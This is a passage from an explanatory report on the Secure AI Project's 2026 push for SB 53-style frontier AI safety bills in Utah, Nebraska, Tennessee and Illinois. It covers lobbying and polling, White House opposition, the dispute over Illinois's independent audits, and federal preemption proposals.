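Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight positions and about $2 million a year to implement the bill, and said it could not do so without extra funding. The estimate may be too high for the final law, because it includes work on incident reports that the September amendments moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The section that creates CalCompute's planning consortium also has no force until the legislature funds it.

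## What has it done in other states, and with what results?

In 2026 the Secure AI Project backed bills modelled on SB 53 in four states. The three in Republican-controlled states failed. The fourth, in Illinois, became law and went further than SB 53.

| State | Bill | Introduced or carried by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | H.B. 286 | Rep. Doug Fiefia (Republican) | Died when the session closed on 6 March |
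| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Sen. Tanya Storer (Republican) | A committee replaced the text; the legislature dropped the bill on 17 April |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 and SB 2171 | Rep. Jason Zachary and Sen. Ken Yager (Republicans) | Passed the House 94–0 on 16 April; no recorded Senate vote |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen and Rep. Daniel Didech (Democrats) | Signed on 6 July |

The three Republican bills combined SB 53's approach to catastrophic risk with new duties to protect children from chatbots. Child safety had broad public support and offered some protection from federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states' broadband funding. But the order also called for Congress to leave state child safety laws alone, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything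 David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article defending the Utah bill.

### Utah

H.B. 286 would have required the largest developers to publish both a child protection plan and a plan for catastrophic risks. The child protection rules would have applied to chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines a child safety risk, which the plan would have had to address, as chatbot behaviour that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

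The bill also protected whistleblowers more broadly than SB 53 and allowed fines of up to $3 million, compared with $1 million in California.

Andrew Doris, the Secure AI Project's senior policy analyst, endorsed H.B. 286 in the bill's announcement (reproduced in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*). He praised Fiefia and said he hoped the legislature would show that transparency and accountability for AI harms "are bipartisan concerns".

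On 12 February, Axios reported, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Model Republic reported that White House officials had repeatedly urged Fiefia to drop the bill, saying no change would satisfy them. A week after the letter, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said states must have a role in regulating AI.

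The bill then stalled. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes the bill's failure to the White House, and the timing supports that. But three other AI bills failed in the same session, including one on companion chatbots that passed the House 68–1 and fell three votes short in the Senate. H.B. 286 might therefore have struggled in the Senate even without the letter. Fiefia said he would keep working on the approach with industry and others before the next session.

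### Nebraska

The group's part in writing a bill is clearest in Nebraska. The Nebraska Legislature's hearing transcript, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), records Doris telling the committee that he had worked with Storer and another senator, Carolyn Bosn, to develop LB 1083. Doris argued that safety testing is a young science and that governments are poorly placed to write detailed technical rules. He said developers should therefore write and publish their own standards, so that the state can "hold them to their own promises".

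LB 1083 covered large chatbot providers, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, and large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also let the attorney general update the definitions of who and what the law covered, a power that California's negotiators had removed from SB 53.

The attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and a parents' group supported the bill at the hearing. The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered* reports that nobody spoke against it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had also opposed SB 53, later opposed the bill in a letter dated 18 March (CCIA, 2026).

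The committee voted 7–0 to advance LB 1083, but with an amendment that replaced the whole text with a different senator's chatbot bill, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). The new text dropped the group's proposed rules on catastrophic risk. It would have barred minors from using chatbots with human-like features, required companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit, and let users and parents sue. The Secure AI Project was not among the groups that had testified for the chatbot bill.

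The legislature indefinitely postponed the amended bill on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Storer has since proposed a study of what Nebraska should do about AI risks to public safety. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* lists the proposal as still in committee.

### Tennessee

The White House appears to have been more willing to negotiate in Tennessee. Doris told the state's AI Advisory Council in mid-April that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the latest text included its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*. The article cites no other source for this, and it is unclear which changes the White House requested.

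The amendments narrowed the bill to developers with over $500 million in revenue and to chatbots with at least a million monthly users and $25 million in annual revenue. They also tightened the definition of catastrophic risk, exempted chatbots for customer service and video games, and let companies publish summaries of their safety practices instead of full internal documents. But they strengthened some of the protections for minors.

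These changes did not satisfy the industry. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that the bill still regulated AI development, which the White House's March 2026 policy framework said states should not do. Doris had argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not set rules for how companies build models.

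On 15 April the Senate sent its version back to committee. The House passed the bill 94–0 the next day and sent it to the Senate. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) lists a first procedural step there on 20 April and nothing after it.

### What the polls asked

Supporters in all three states cited polls with very large majorities:

- **Utah:** 90% supported requiring developers to adopt safety protocols to manage critical risks and protect children, and 71% worried more that the state would regulate AI too little.
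- **Nebraska:** 85% of 500 registered voters supported a similar requirement. Asked about the state's approach, 61% worried more about too little regulation and 19% about too much.
- **Tennessee:** 94% of 503 people wanted AI companies to publish child protection plans, and 67% wanted the state to act without waiting for Congress, according to the Memphis Flyer.

According to the announcement of H.B. 286, 90% of Utah voters "support the bill", but the question it describes was about a general requirement. People can like safety protocols without having a view on a bill's penalties or reporting rules. The questions also combined child safety with other risks, so the Utah and Nebraska results do not show how many people would support rules on catastrophic risk alone.

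Encode, a fellow sponsor of SB 53, commissioned a Utah poll and used its results in mass text messages to voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). This was probably the same poll, since Encode also took part in the bill's announcement. Anchor Research conducted the Tennessee survey. Storer did not tell the Nebraska committee who paid for the poll she cited, but its main question had almost the same wording as the Utah poll's.

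### Lobbying and the charge of partisanship

The same *Washington Examiner* investigation, published in April 2026, described the three campaigns as a coordinated effort by two groups "with ties to the Left". It drew on public records to report that:

- Encode and the Secure AI Project together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, not counting staff time.
- They hired the same Nebraska firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January. Storer introduced LB 1083 on 15 January.
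- Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced H.B. 286. The donation came from Encode alone.
- Both groups registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before legislators introduced the bills there, and they appeared to share a firm in Tennessee as well.

The article does not break down the $50,000 by group, so the Secure AI Project could have spent anywhere from a small share to most of it.

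The evidence of coordination is strong, but the evidence of left-wing control is weaker, especially for the Secure AI Project. For Encode, the article cites money from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the liberal billionaire who founded eBay. For the Secure AI Project, it cites Beckstead's and the policy director's past work at Open Philanthropy, which the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz funds. It reports no donation from Moskovitz to the group, but the suspicion is hard to dispel without a public donor list.

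A spokesman replied that the group was "proud to support both Republican and Democratic legislators" and that elected officials often approached it because the public wanted safeguards on AI. The bills had conservative support. LegiScan lists 16 sponsors for the Tennessee House bill, 15 of them Republicans. Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended H.B. 286 in the Washington Examiner article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). He argued that conservatives normally want powerful institutions to be accountable, and that the administration should have proposed fixes to the bill.

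A fairer criticism is that voters could easily have taken the Tennessee campaign for a local organisation. The two groups ran it under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety, although they are based in Washington and San Francisco.

### Illinois and the audit dispute

Illinois's SB 315 imposes most of the same duties as SB 53, but it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state AI law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

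The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and lists any material departures. Developers must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

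Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, testified for the bill. According to Capitol News Illinois, he told legislators that three leading AI companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The debate at a House committee hearing in May was mostly about audits. Beecher Local and NPR Illinois misspelled his name as "Scott Weiser" in their reports of that hearing.

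Opponents said the bill would make companies hire "auditors who don't exist". Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected to the lack of accredited auditors and said the bill was unclear about what an audit would be based on. NetChoice (2026) said there were no recognised standards or established methods for such audits, yet companies could face multimillion-dollar penalties.

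Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had raised similar objections to AI audits in general at a Senate hearing in April (Pensyl 2026, *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*). She warned that the quality of AI auditors could vary widely because no professional body certifies them, and that giving outsiders access to AI systems creates its own security risks. She preferred internal risk management and impact assessments.

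Wisor replied that specialists in evaluating AI and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the work. He also told WIRED that AI companies currently "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

His reply is fairly convincing on who could do the audits. Much of the work is checking whether a company followed its own published procedures, which is close to what large audit firms already do. His reply is less convincing on standards. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these do not yet include a way to judge whether a developer properly tested a model for, say, its ability to help make a weapon. Two auditors could examine the same tests and reach different conclusions. The audit rule takes effect in January 2028, which leaves about a year and a half from the bill's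 passage to develop better methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and Didech cited company support as evidence that developers could accept the audits. Other technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The House passed it unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, although the Trump administration had asked states to wait for a national framework.

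### Federal proposals to override state laws

Congress could still undo much of this by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. It is unclear whether the president's executive order can do so by itself. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state rules, but Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court without clearer authority from Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. Wilson Sonsini thought Illinois's audits might make it more exposed to a challenge than California or New York.

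In June a bipartisan group of House members led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would replace them with federal rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers that state attorneys general could enforce. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, far more than under SB 53.

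The draft could therefore strengthen enforcement while stopping states from adding stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI (not the Secure AI Project) opposed the preemption clause.

A Senate draft in September went further on both federal regulation and preemption. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws. The dispute over preemption was still unresolved in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described a privacy group's continuing fight against it.

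The Secure AI Project has said less in public about these proposals than its allies have. It has come closest to taking a position in Tennessee, where Doris called the state bill "a bridge to potential federal action" in a presentation. If Congress passed a comparable standard for reporting incidents, Tennessee officials could accept compliance with that standard in place of the state's own rule.

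That approach lets the state keep a decision that preemption would take away. Illinois is stricter about accepting a federal standard, which must also match the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits.
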